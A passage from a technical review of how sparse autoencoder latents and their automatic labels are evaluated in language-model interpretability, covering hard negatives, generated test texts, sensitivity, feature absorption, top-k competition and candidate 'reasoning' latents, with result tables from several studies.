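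Good and bad SAEs are hard to tell apart by score when poor labels can score above 0.8. Karvonen and colleagues note that automated interpretability scores often fail to distinguish SAE designs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports an average score of 0.87 for baselines with random components and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. On a set of 14 texts, a gap of 0.03 would amount to less than half a text per latent.

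Wang and colleagues tested whether SAEs with higher label scores on SAEBench were also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models and amplified individual latents while each model wrote. A judge rated how well the output expressed the concept, followed the user's instruction and read as fluent text. The SAE with the higher label score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The link disappeared when they used only the latents with the largest effect on the model's next-word predictions. Wrong labels are one possible reason why a high label score doesn't guarantee good steering. Another is that a latent can detect a concept reliably without having much influence on what the model writes.

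### Why random texts rarely expose a broad label

Using equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts removes the reward for always answering "no", but it does little to catch labels that are too broad if the non-activating texts are random.

Suppose that in every 10,000 texts, a latent fires on one, and its label fits that one and ten others. These ten near-misses make up one text in 1,000. The latent fires on one in eleven of the texts that fit its label, a sensitivity of 9%. As in the earlier "bank" example, ten random texts have only about a 1% chance of including a near-miss, and 100 have about a 10% chance. In a test with 100 activating and 100 random texts, a judge that applied the label perfectly would score 99.95% on average. A researcher would need about 2,300 random texts for a 90% chance of including at least one near-miss.

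Random texts are better at exposing an overly broad label when it describes something common. "Punctuation" fits almost every text, so the judge would wrongly accept most of the random ones and the score would fall. Labels go undetected when they are too broad for their latent but describe something rare in the corpus, such as "software development" for a latent that responds to one programming language.

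A label like that could also fit many other latents. *SAEExplainer* checked for this among 2,000 latents for Llama-3.1-8B. It took the 10% of latent pairs with the least similar directions and counted how many were also among the 10% with the most similar labels. If labels were unrelated to directions, the overlap would be 10%. It was 16% for Neuronpedia's default labels and 7% for labels that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote.

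In one such pair, the default labels were "technical terms related to web development and design" and "technical terms related to databases and software development". *SAEExplainer* labelled the first latent as HTML and CSS elements, especially page layout and styling, and the second as code for filling and restructuring databases. The vague labels might score about as well as the precise ones in a test against random web pages.

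### Texts that resemble the activating ones

A stricter test uses hard negatives, which resemble the activating texts but don't activate the latent. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* measured the difference this makes for 100 random latents from an SAE for each of eight language models. Qwen2.5-32B wrote the labels and Mistral Small judged them, and then the two models swapped roles. For each latent, the judge compared up to 50 activating texts, drawn from all four quarters of the activation range, with up to 50 random texts that didn't activate the latent. It then compared the activating texts with up to 50 non-activating texts on which another latent with a similar direction fired.

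Each result is an AUROC, the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen text that activates the latent above a randomly chosen text that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

| SAE trained on | Qwen's labels, random negatives | Qwen's labels, hard negatives | Mistral's labels, random negatives | Mistral's labels, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
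| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Average of all eight | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

The score fell in all 16 comparisons, by 0.04 to 0.16. Hard negatives also removed most of the differences between models. The labels for Gemma-2-9B looked clearly better than those for GPT-2 against random texts, but did no better against similar texts. The extra points may have come from identifying a text's general subject, which is enough to reject a random passage.

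The labeller had seen weak examples as well as strong ones, so labels based only on top examples might score differently. The researchers chose the hard negatives because a similar latent fired on them, not because they fitted the label, so many may have been easy to reject.

A low score against hard negatives doesn't always mean the label is wrong, however. An SAE sometimes represents part of a concept with a neighbouring latent. If a hard negative activates that neighbour and contains the labelled concept, the judge will match it to the label and be marked wrong, even though the label describes the concept well. The low score then comes from a gap in the latent's coverage.

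Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, treat a label as a hypothesis to disprove. They argue that automatic labels tend to be too broad and to leave out cases where a latent responds to more than one concept. They therefore choose negative sentences by similarity, and report that these falsify labels more effectively.

People have trouble with close negatives too. In a test for *SAEExplainer*, three annotators each judged 50 latents. For each latent, they read a label and two similar texts, one that strongly activated it and one that didn't activate it, and chose the text that better fitted the label. Guessing would get 25 right on average.

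| Who or what wrote the labels | Average correct, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default labeller | 31.0 |
| GPT-5 | 37.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.7 |
| SAEExplainer | 43.7 |

If annotators guessed whenever a label wasn't enough to decide, the default labels were enough for only about a quarter of the pairs. The activating texts were strong examples, which labels usually fit best. The figures are rough because each annotator judged only 50 latents, but the gap between the default labels and the best ones is large.

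### Counting the two errors separately

A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a label is too narrow or too broad. In 2023, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* separated the two errors. It tested whether each neuron in GPT-2 XL fired on all texts that fitted the label GPT-4 had written for it, and on no others. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates. The study also intervened on the neurons and found that the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts in their labels.

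A year later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI scored explanations without a judge. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the method explained each latent with n-grams, which are short sequences of tokens, and measured the precision and recall of these explanations on new text. Precision is the share of the explanation's matches on which the latent fires, and recall is the share of the latent's activations that the explanation matches.

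The riverbank latent shows why both are necessary. Suppose the corpus contains 2,000 uses of "bank" and the latent fires on 100 of them, 60 of which are in the phrase "river bank".

| Pattern | Matches | Matches on which the latent fires | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bank" | 2,000 | 100 | 5% | 100% |
| "river bank" | 60 | 60 | 100% | 60% |

A test based only on whether the pattern matched the latent's activations would score "bank" higher. Here the pattern predicts the latent, so the pattern's precision is the latent's sensitivity and the pattern's recall is the latent's specificity. Exact patterns make counting easy, but they can't express labels such as "sarcasm" or "events that someone has postponed".

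### Writing new texts from the label

Hard negatives require a search for texts that resemble the activating ones. Another approach is to have a language model write texts from the label alone, then run those texts through the model under study and check whether the latent activates. If the label is ten times too broad, many of the new texts should fail to activate the latent, even if texts like them are rare in the corpus.

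*SAEExplainer* includes a version of this test. A generating model writes ten sentences of 15 to 30 words that should strongly activate the latent if its label is right. A sentence passes if the latent's highest activation on it is more than half the latent's maximum on Neuronpedia, and the label's score is the share of sentences that pass. The study scored 300 latents in each of two layers of Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-8B.

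| Who or what wrote the labels | Sentences that passed, lowest and highest of the six layers |
|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default labeller | 16% to 38% |
| GPT-5 | 19% to 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% to 56% |
| SAEExplainer | 27% to 58% |

The study also used an easier test, adapted from the 2023 work on neurons. The generating model writes five sentences that fit the label and five unrelated ones, and the label passes if the first group has a higher average activation. Depending on the layer, only 38% to 70% of Neuronpedia's default labels passed. A label also fails if neither group activates the latent, which may explain many of the failures.

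Neuronpedia's default label for latent 1943 in layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A sentence about putting a button inside an HTML template fits that label well but didn't activate the latent. *SAEExplainer* gave a much narrower label: the programming language Dart, its core library and related terms from Flutter, a toolkit for building apps. A sentence written from that label produced an activation of 135.5, far above Neuronpedia's recorded maximum of 80.6.

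The other is the "Hates" latent described earlier, which GPT-5 had labelled as third-person singular verbs. Its activation was zero on the test sentence, which contained three such verbs ("checks", "signs" and "sends"), but 12.4 on a list of invented film titles containing "Hates", more than four times the recorded maximum. The paper shows only one sentence for each label, so these cases illustrate the test but don't measure how often labels fail it.

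An ordinary detection test would probably give the "verbs" label a low score, because almost any passage contains a third-person verb and a judge should accept many random texts. The "web development" label could easily score well, because a judge would probably accept Dart code as coding syntax and reject most random texts, which contain no code. Only a test with other kinds of code would show that the label is too broad.

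Small changes in wording can also decide the result. While training its labeller, the *SAEExplainer* team recorded the labels it gave the same latents at three stages:

| Training stage | Latent 9386, Llama-3.1-8B | Passed | Latent 16352, Gemma-2-9B | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | naval ships and their specifications | 0 of 10 | HTML tags and their attributes | 0 of 10 |
| Second | shipbuilding and naval history, especially ship classes and their fates | 8 of 10 | the opening tag of a table footnote | 0 of 10 |
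| Third | building and commissioning ships, especially for the Royal Navy, including cancellations | 10 of 10 | opening and closing superscript tags | 10 of 10 |

None of the ten sentences written from the label "Naval ships and their specifications" activated the latent strongly enough to pass, even though the label would look reasonable to anyone who read it beside passages about the Royal Navy.

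Because the pass mark is half the maximum activation, this test is much better at detecting labels that are too broad than labels that are too narrow. For the volcano latent, the pass mark is 0.35. All sentences written from the label "volcanoes" would pass, but sentences about earthquakes would fail because they activate the latent at only 0.1. The label "volcanoes and earthquakes" describes the latent better, but it would score 50% if it produced five sentences on each topic. As in simulation, the test favors labels that fit only the top of the activation range.

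*SAEExplainer* also used activation as a reward during training, preferring labels whose texts produced the highest activations. Its lead on this test is therefore not surprising, even though the evaluation used different prompts. When the labeller chose from ten candidate labels instead of two, more sentences passed, but the labels became worse at describing how the latent affected the model's output. The researchers suggest that choosing labels for high activation narrows their meaning.

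A correct label can also score badly for practical reasons. The generating model is prompted for single sentences in natural English, which doesn't suit a latent that fires on Korean text, long tables or the fourth item in a list. The model also tends to write typical examples, so it may miss the unusual cases where a latent doesn't fire. Generating texts from the activating examples instead of a label would test the latent itself.

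### Is the labeller or the latent at fault?

A label can fail because the labeller missed a pattern or because there was no pattern to find. *DECODE* tried to separate these causes for all 16,384 latents in an SAE for one layer of Gemma-2-9B. Each latent had three labels, from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Three interpretability researchers separately read examples from across the activation range, compared them with the labels and assigned latents to categories. A classifier then extended each researcher's decisions to the remaining latents.

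| Researcher | Labels fit | Labeller at fault | Latent at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8,403 (51%) | 801 (5%) | 7,180 (44%) |
| Second | 7,567 (46%) | 1,430 (9%) | 7,387 (45%) |
| Third | 7,319 (45%) | 1,410 (9%) | 7,655 (47%) |

The researchers attributed a failure to the labeller if it missed a shared word part, topic or tone, and to the latent if its examples had no coherent pattern or if it and another latent split one concept arbitrarily. They attributed 84% to 90% of failures to the latents, nearly always because they found no pattern in the examples. If they are right, better labelling would fix only a small share of the failures.

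Arbitrary splits were rare (18 to 57 latents per researcher), but they can go unnoticed when each label is scored separately. Latent 13143 fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which activated latent 13256. Each label fitted its latent's examples, and the first researcher noticed the problem only by reading the two sets side by side.

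The study also compared the researchers with a rule that used only scores from simple label tests, including detection and fuzzing, and the similarity between latents. One of the study's authors assigned reference categories to 233 latents with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The rule correctly identified only 10% of the latents that the author considered patternless, while the three researchers, with the help of their classifiers, identified between 67% and 87%. The rule classified 58% of these patternless latents as well explained, so their labels passed an automatic check even though a person who read the examples found nothing for a label to describe. But the rule was lenient, because its cut-off for the average score was 0.35, which is below the 0.5 that the paper gives as the score for guessing.

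The table's totals are much less certain than they look. Each researcher assigned a final category by hand to only 85 to 106 latents, about 0.6% of the SAE, and the classifier did the rest. The study measured agreement with the reference categories by macro-F1, which averages a combined precision and recall score across categories, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers' decisions scored 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29. Overall, the three sessions scored 0.37 to 0.41, only slightly better than the rule's 0.36. Combining all three researchers' decisions raised the overall score to 0.62.

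The reference latents were harder than average because the system had chosen many of them for being ambiguous, so the classifier may do better on the rest. The study therefore gives stronger support to the finding that patternless latents were the main cause of failure than to any individual category. For example, the number of latents whose labels missed a shared word part ranged from 70 to 1,187, depending on the researcher.

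The researchers' agreement on the main cause is also weaker evidence than agreement between three independent studies would be, because they all saw the same kind of display and their classifiers relied partly on interpretability scores. A latent with a wrong label and a high score could therefore be counted as well explained without anyone reading its examples.

"No pattern" may sometimes mean only that the researcher didn't find one. The researcher spent about a minute or less on each decision, with 20 examples available per latent. For latent 10361, three labellers agreed on the label "missing". The second researcher found few matches and rejected it, but later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted it. The authors also acknowledge that the category may include latents that respond to several concepts, and latents that are easier to understand from their effect on the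 model's output than from the texts that activate them.

The three researchers made little use of the scores. One ignored them, another said they had hardly any influence, and the third used them to confirm decisions but never changed a decision because of them. One researcher instead wanted to type in new text and see whether the latent fired, because the fixed examples left some questions unanswered.

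## Does a latent fire whenever its concept is present?

Activating examples can't show whether a latent fires whenever its concept is present, because the latent fired on every one of them. To measure this sensitivity, a researcher has to collect texts that contain the concept, and choose them without using the latent.

To find texts that contain a latent's concept, a researcher can search a corpus for ones that fit the latent's label, as a study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) did, or have a language model write some. But if the latent doesn't fire on one of these texts, the label may be wrong. Suppose a latent labelled "harmful requests" doesn't fire on a request for help with blackmail. The latent may detect harmful requests in general and have missed this one. Or it may respond only to requests about drugs and weapons, in which case the label is too broad and blackmail falls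 outside the latent's concept.

### Ten new texts and no label

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Claire Tian, Katherine Tian and Nathan Hu avoided this ambiguity by leaving the label out. They tested each latent in four steps:

1. Search 2 million tokens for activations, and cut out each activating token with the ten tokens on either side of it.
2. Give 15 of these snippets to GPT-4.1-mini, with the active tokens marked. Ten are the strongest and five come from importance-weighted sampling.
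3. Ask for new texts that keep whatever the snippets have in common and vary only as much as they do.
4. Run ten new texts through the model and the SAE. The latent's sensitivity is the share on which it fires, however weakly.

In early trials, the researchers also put an automatic label in the prompt. The new texts were then less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some labels were too general.

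The most detailed results come from an SAE with about 1 million latents for Gemma 2 2B, part of Google DeepMind's public Gemma Scope collection. The researchers drew 10,000 latents at random and kept 2,061. They dropped any latent that had fewer than 15 activating snippets, or that stopped firing on more than a tenth of its snippets when the surrounding text was removed.

Most of the remaining latents had high sensitivity, but some with high interpretability scores did not. Of the 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. With only ten texts per latent, some low results are due to chance. If all 1,347 had a true sensitivity of 0.85, about 13 would still fire on five texts or fewer, but it would be almost impossible for any to fire on two or fewer, so chance can't explain the 23.

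Across all the latents, sensitivity had a correlation of only 0.24 with the interpretability score and almost no correlation with how often a latent fires. Some latents had high sensitivity but a low interpretability score. When the researchers read examples for these latents, most of the latents seemed interpretable, and the researchers attributed the low scores to noise in the automated test.

### Did the silent texts contain the concept?

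A low result is weak evidence if GPT-4.1-mini misunderstood the examples. To check for this, human raters compared 102 texts with real activating snippets, without knowing where each text came from. All the latents had interpretability scores of at least 0.9.

| Source of the text | Texts | Rated "indistinguishable" from the real snippets |
|---|---|---|
| Written for this latent, but did not activate it | 62 | 79% |
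| Another real activating snippet | 24 | 83% |
| Written for a different latent | 16 | 0% |

The raters judged only one of the 62 silent texts to be unrelated to the snippets. The comparison with real snippets is rough, because 83% of 24 texts is compatible with a true figure between about 64% and 93%. One of the paper's authors also helped with the rating. Still, if GPT-4.1-mini had often missed the concept, it's unlikely that the raters would have placed the silent texts so close to the real ones.

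GPT-4.1-mini also did not simply copy its examples. New texts shared a run of five or more tokens with real snippets in 3.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for pairs of real snippets.

A text can look right to people and still lack what the latent responds to. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes two latents that seem to split the letter L between them. One fires on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and the other on tokens that begin with a capital. A rater who ignored case would judge "lake" and "London" equally good matches for either latent, and count one of them as a miss. Each latent fires consistently on its own case, but anyone who relies on the label "starts with L" will wrongly expect it to fire on both.

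A latent can also fail to fire because the key word comes early in the text. In around 30% of the new texts, five or fewer tokens came before the word on which the latent should have fired, and these texts failed to activate it more often. Most of them still activated it, so the word's early position probably explains only some of the low results.

### Clear cases and simple latents

The test probably overstates how sensitive latents are on ordinary text. Two-thirds of the snippets come from the top of the activation range, and the rest are skewed towards it. For the volcano latent, about 12 of the 15 snippets would be about volcanoes, so most of the new texts would be too. Such texts activate the latent at 0.7, well above zero. The test would include few borderline cases, such as a passing mention of a volcano, which a latent is most likely to miss.

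The selection of latents also raises the average. A latent that needs a lot of preceding text, such as one that follows the plot of a story, would fail on its own shortened snippets and be excluded. In the paper's appendix, the average sensitivity across 112 smaller SAEs was 0.83 before the researchers removed such latents and 0.98 afterwards. Some of the removed latents may be reliable on longer texts, so neither figure is the true average.

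Rare latents are missing as well, since a latent needs at least 15 activations in 2 million tokens to be included. The missing latents would include many that researchers most want to find because they respond to something unusual.

### Wider dictionaries

Tian and colleagues also compared 29 Gemma Scope SAEs of different sizes. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for those with about 65,000 latents, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with about 1 million. Sensitivity still fell with size after they adjusted for how often latents fire. It also fell with size among the 112 smaller SAEs, which covered seven designs and two language models.

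The true fall may be steeper, because the average for the largest dictionary comes from a more select group of latents. The researchers had to drop 79% of its latents because of the shortened snippets, compared with 51% for the smaller dictionaries.

Among SAEs of the same size, sensitivity was higher in those that allowed more latents to fire on each token. Both patterns make sense if latents in a large, sparse dictionary fire in place of one another, an effect Chanin and colleagues had found a year earlier.

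### When a specific latent takes over

An SAE might have one latent for "starts with S" and another for "short". The training penalty is lower when only one of them fires on the token "short", although a reader would expect both to fire because the word starts with S.

Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a direction p and "short" by a direction c, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. The vector for "short" is then p + c, and an SAE can rebuild it perfectly in two ways:

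| | Latents that fire | Activations | Penalty (sum of activations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | "starts with S" and "short" | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Merged latent | "short" only, with output direction (p + c)/√2 | √2 | 1.41 |

Training favours the merged latent. The "starts with S" latent must then not fire on "short", which is possible if its encoder weights are w = p − c. On "sun", whose vector contains p but not c, w · x is 1. On "short", whose vector contains both, it is 1 − 1 = 0. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, because the specific latent absorbs part of the general one.

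They first produced it in a toy model with four concepts represented by perpendicular directions. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then changed the data so that one concept, present in 5% of inputs, occurred only with another, present in 25%. The latent for the more common concept stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present. Its sensitivity fell to 80%, although the concept itself had not changed and the latent still fired only when that concept was present.

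### The missing word

To look for absorption in a real model, the researchers chose first letters as the concept, because every token has a right answer. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal vectors, to recognise each letter. The probe showed which tokens a good detector could get right, and no SAE latent did as well.

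Latent 6510 in one of the SAEs looked like a "starts with S" latent, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81. In a test prompt with several S words, it fired on all of them except "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", fired on that word instead.

Latent 1085 also carried the information about the letter. Its output direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fired about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 normally does on S words, so it added roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction to the model's internal vector.

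The researchers then set each latent to zero in turn and measured how much the model's preference for the correct letter changed. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. The effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's output direction and then repeated the test. So the model was using latent 1085 to spell the word, which would be hard to guess from the label "short".

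The top-activating examples for latent 6510 would contain only S words, and a broader sample would contain mostly S words too. Neither would show that one common word was missing. The label could mention this exception, but there may be many exceptions, and they depend on which latents this SAE learned.

*A is for Absorption* reports the same problem in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. The study counted a case only if none of the first-letter latents fired, the probe still classified the letter correctly, and one other latent had a much larger effect on the model's spelling than any other. This excludes cases where two latents shared the effect or a first-letter latent fired weakly, so the true rate is probably higher.

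The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then, the model has copied the first letter to the end of the prompt, so changing the vector for the original word has little effect on the answer. Tests on first letters also don't show how often absorption affects concepts such as bias or deceptive behaviour, where a missed case would matter far more. Like "starts with S", those concepts have specific forms, but nobody has a complete list of those forms.

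Absorption can't fully explain why wide dictionaries are less sensitive. Tian and colleagues tested Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, and found that they also lost sensitivity as they got larger.

### Competition for a limited number of places

In SAEs that keep only the k largest activations on each token, a latent can fail to fire because k others scored higher. If k is 3 and the four highest scores are 5.0, 3.1, 1.22 and 1.20, the latent at 1.22 fires and the latent at 1.20 does not. A small change in wording could reverse their order, even if both latents' concepts are as present as before.

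In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) counted how many of the latents active on a short text were also active on a paraphrase of it. They used GPT-4o to write the paraphrases and checked by hand that the meaning was preserved. They trained SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of k, using three random starts for each combination.

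| Latents kept (k) | Sensitivity of "rare" latents | Texts with a gap below 0.01 at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Keeping more latents (a larger k) made them less reliable. Scores further down the ranking are closer together, so as k grows, the gap shrinks between the lowest-scoring latent kept and the highest-scoring one dropped, and a smaller change is enough to swap them. But reconstruction improved. In the largest dictionary, the error fell from 1.35 to 0.89 as k rose from 32 to 128, so a researcher who looked only at reconstruction would have chosen the least reliable SAE. Dictionary size hardly mattered, with averages of 0.575, 0.589 and 0.570 from smallest to largest.

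In an SAE with k = 128, the researchers sorted the latents by how far above the cutoff they were on the original text. The one-eighth of latents closest to the cutoff fell below it on the paraphrase 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the one-eighth farthest from it. For example, one original text called the band BIGBANG "one of those musical entities that transcends language". The paraphrase called it a musical group that surpasses language barriers, and one latent dropped from 128th place to 155th, below the cutoff.

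However, a latent can lose its place in the top 128 without having been active. When k is large, some latents make the top 128 with a negative score, and ReLU then sets them to zero. The 94% probably includes many of these, because the sorted cases number almost exactly 128 for each of 295 pairs of texts. The BIGBANG latent may have been inactive all along. The table's sensitivities count only positive activations, so they don't have this problem.

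The table has other limits. Huang and colleagues averaged each text's token vectors into one before applying the SAE, whereas a latent normally fires on single tokens. Their "rare" latents fired on between 0.5% and 5% of a large sample of vectors, which is fairly often for a latent. In the largest dictionary, with k = 128, about three-quarters of the latents that ever fired did so even less often, and the researchers left these out of the averages because they had too few examples. Some latents should also stop firing when a text is paraphrased. For example, a paraphrase of a sentence about perpetuating stereotypes may well drop the word "perpetuate", and a latent for that word should then not fire.

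### More active latents: better or worse?

These results seem to contradict the earlier ones. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity rose with the number of active latents and fell with dictionary size, whereas Huang and colleagues found that sensitivity fell with the number of active latents and barely changed with dictionary size.

The two studies looked at different activations. Tian and colleagues imitated a latent's strongest examples, on which it fires far above the cutoff. Huang and colleagues followed every latent that was active on a text, including those barely above the cutoff. Raising k from 32 to 128 makes room for 96 more active latents, all with lower scores than the first 32, so it lowers average reliability even if the strongest latents remain just as reliable. The dictionaries also differed in size. The largest in the GPT-2 experiment had 12,288 latents, about a fifth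 as many as the smallest in the Gemma Scope comparison.

If this explanation is right, having either few or many active latents causes problems. When few can fire, specific latents absorb cases from general ones, and when many can fire, more of them fire by a narrow margin. Chanin and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in latents for a word's first letter. In SAEs with few active latents, these latents tended to be right when they fired but missed many words. In SAEs with many active latents, they tended to miss few words but often fired on the wrong ones.

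Narrow margins also occur in SAEs that don't keep a fixed number of latents. Huang and colleagues repeated the paraphrase test on a Gemma Scope SAE, in which each latent fires when it exceeds its own threshold, regardless of how strong the others are. Of the activations closest to the threshold, 62% disappeared on the paraphrase, compared with 1.5% of those farthest above it. A label that fits a latent's weak activations may therefore describe texts on which the latent fires only occasionally.

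Extra training with an added penalty can reduce the problem. The penalty applies when latents just below the cutoff on a paraphrase come too close to, or overtake, a latent that was active on the original. On texts not used to design the method, the sensitivity of "rare" latents in GPT-2 rose from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no loss in reconstruction. The penalty had little effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where sensitivity was already 0.93, and a negligible effect on Gemma-2-9B.

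### A shovel and a yellow shovel

A paraphrase changes many words at once. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) only added an adjective before a noun, comparing "This is a shovel" with sentences such as "This is a yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents that fire on the noun should still fire, perhaps along with some for the colour.

The study used 200 nouns with five adjectives each and looked only at the noun's tokens. Of the latents active on a noun without the adjectives, it measured the share that were inactive with them. If 100 latents fire on "shovel" alone and 40 of them don't fire on it in "yellow shovel", that share is 40%.

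Losses were typically between 20% and 60%. They were smallest in the early layers and reached about 50% in deeper layers after a single adjective. Four more adjectives added roughly 20 percentage points, but the first adjective usually caused the largest loss. The pattern was broadly the same in eight language models, from GPT-2 Small to Gemma 3 27B.

An SAE that keeps exactly k latents could never pass this test, because each newly active latent pushes out another. The Gemma SAEs apply a separate threshold to each latent, so this can't explain their losses. Absorption might explain them if "yellow shovel" had activated a more specific latent that replaced a general one. Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption is the main cause, because Matryoshka SAEs showed similar losses. They also simulated interference between directions that are not quite at right angles, and concluded that it was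 unlikely to account for losses of this size and pattern.

In the smallest Gemma 3 model, up to about 60% of the lost latents, depending on the layer, had been active in an earlier layer. On the noun itself, around 80% of these now had scores close to zero rather than strongly negative ones, which suggests that their signal had faded without the new vector pointing strongly away from them. In Mistral 7B, almost all such latents had strongly negative scores, so the explanation may differ between models.

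Bolik and colleagues counted every latent that fired on the noun, whatever it responded to, so these figures don't measure how often "shovel" latents miss shovels. A latent for words that directly follow "a" should fire on "shovel" in "This is a shovel" and stop once "yellow" comes between the two words, which would help explain why the first adjective has the largest effect. The latents that stopped firing also had slightly lower interpretability scores than those that kept firing. Comparing "This is a shovel" with a sentence that changes the neighbouring words but adds no property, such as "This, I think, is a shovel", would show how much of the loss is unrelated to the colour.

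## What happened when specific published labels were tested?

In 2025 and 2026, three groups of researchers checked what particular latents respond to. Two studied latents linked to model behaviors, namely reasoning and lying. The third studied latents for ordinary subjects, such as Italy and living rooms, where labels are easier to check.

### Latents for reasoning

Some language models write out a long series of steps before they answer a question, and several groups have searched SAEs for latents that track this reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes their methods. In 2025, Venhoff, Chen and Li, each with colleagues, compared activations on reasoning text and other text, and kept the latents with the largest differences. Galichin and colleagues (2025) listed reasoning words and looked for latents that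 fire selectively on them. Steering with the latents found by comparing activations made models reason at greater length and with more confidence, which seemed to support calling them "reasoning latents".

But reasoning text also uses words like "wait", "but" and "let" more often than other text does. A latent that responded only to "wait" would therefore be much more active on reasoning text. Steering it would make the model write "wait" more often, which might lengthen the reasoning even if the latent had nothing to do with logic.

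Ma and colleagues therefore set three conditions for a genuine reasoning latent:

- It fires reliably on reasoning and much less on other text.
- It does not fire on other text merely because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning.
- It keeps firing when a paraphrase changes the wording but not the logic.

To find candidates, they took 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 texts from the Pile, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded each latent's highest activation in each text. They then ranked the latents by Cohen's d:

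d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / pooled standard deviation

The top 100 latents became the candidates. Ma's team repeated this for different combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, which they call configurations. One of the SAEs came from Galichin and colleagues, but Ma's team chose its own candidates from it. The results therefore test the selection method more directly than they test the latents that earlier papers named.

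The candidates' average d was between 0.68 and 1.04, which by convention is a medium to large difference, but activations on the two kinds of text still overlapped a lot. In one configuration, the researchers also ranked latents by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. Even the 100 latents selected this way averaged only 0.67.

The candidates also depended on which reasoning texts the researchers used. One dataset contained difficult mathematics problems and the other contained questions from many fields. In six layers of two Gemma 3 models, the lists of 100 candidates from each dataset had only 11 to 32 latents in common. If the candidates tracked reasoning in general, the lists should have overlapped more.

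### Three tokens in 64

To test the second condition, the researchers found the tokens that most strongly activated each candidate in the reasoning texts and inserted a few of them into passages from the Pile. In the simplest versions, they put three tokens into a 64-token passage, either at the start, at scattered positions or in place of random words. Other versions used phrases of two or three tokens. They compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones and classified each candidate by the largest effect among the eight versions.

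Adding up the counts for the 14 main configurations gives:

| Effect of the inserted tokens | Cohen's d | Share of 1,400 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Negligible | below 0.2 | 26% |

Ma and colleagues report that the tokens activated between 45% and 90% of the candidates across 22 configurations. That range holds for the 14 main configurations, but the range across all 22 is 43% to 96%.

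"Activated" includes some very weak effects. If activations followed bell curves, a d of 0.2 would mean that an altered passage had a higher activation than an unaltered one about 56% of the time. In two older Gemma 2 models, the tokens had a large effect on only 1% to 8% of candidates, and most of the effects counted as activation were small. Picking the best of eight versions is less of a problem, because with 500 passages in each group, a given version would reach a d of 0.2 by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

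For many candidates, however, inserting tokens had as large an effect as real reasoning. In eight of the 14 main configurations, the average d was higher for the inserted tokens than for the reasoning texts. In one layer of Gemma-3-12B, inserting tokens raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 that reasoning text produced. But the median candidate rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text, so a few strongly firing latents account for most of the apparent match.

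### Counterexamples written by a language model

Candidate latents that barely responded to inserted tokens might still respond to a longer pattern of wording. To test this, the researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, the strongest examples for up to 20 of these latents in each configuration. For each latent, Gemini proposed a pattern it might detect. Gemini then wrote passages that fitted the pattern but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased the reasoning examples to avoid the pattern.

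A passage without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the latent at more than half the latent's maximum on the reasoning examples. A paraphrase counted if it activated the latent at less than 5% of that maximum. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped once it had three counterexamples of each kind.

None of the 248 latents tested in the main configurations met the conditions, and neither did any of 117 latents from three further models. The paper prints examples for one layer of Gemma-3-4B, including these:

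| Latent | Pattern that Gemini identified | Activated by | Silent on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 163 | "To do this, one first needs to …, then must …" | Directions to a ruined temple in the jungle | A discussion of attention mechanisms in image captioning |
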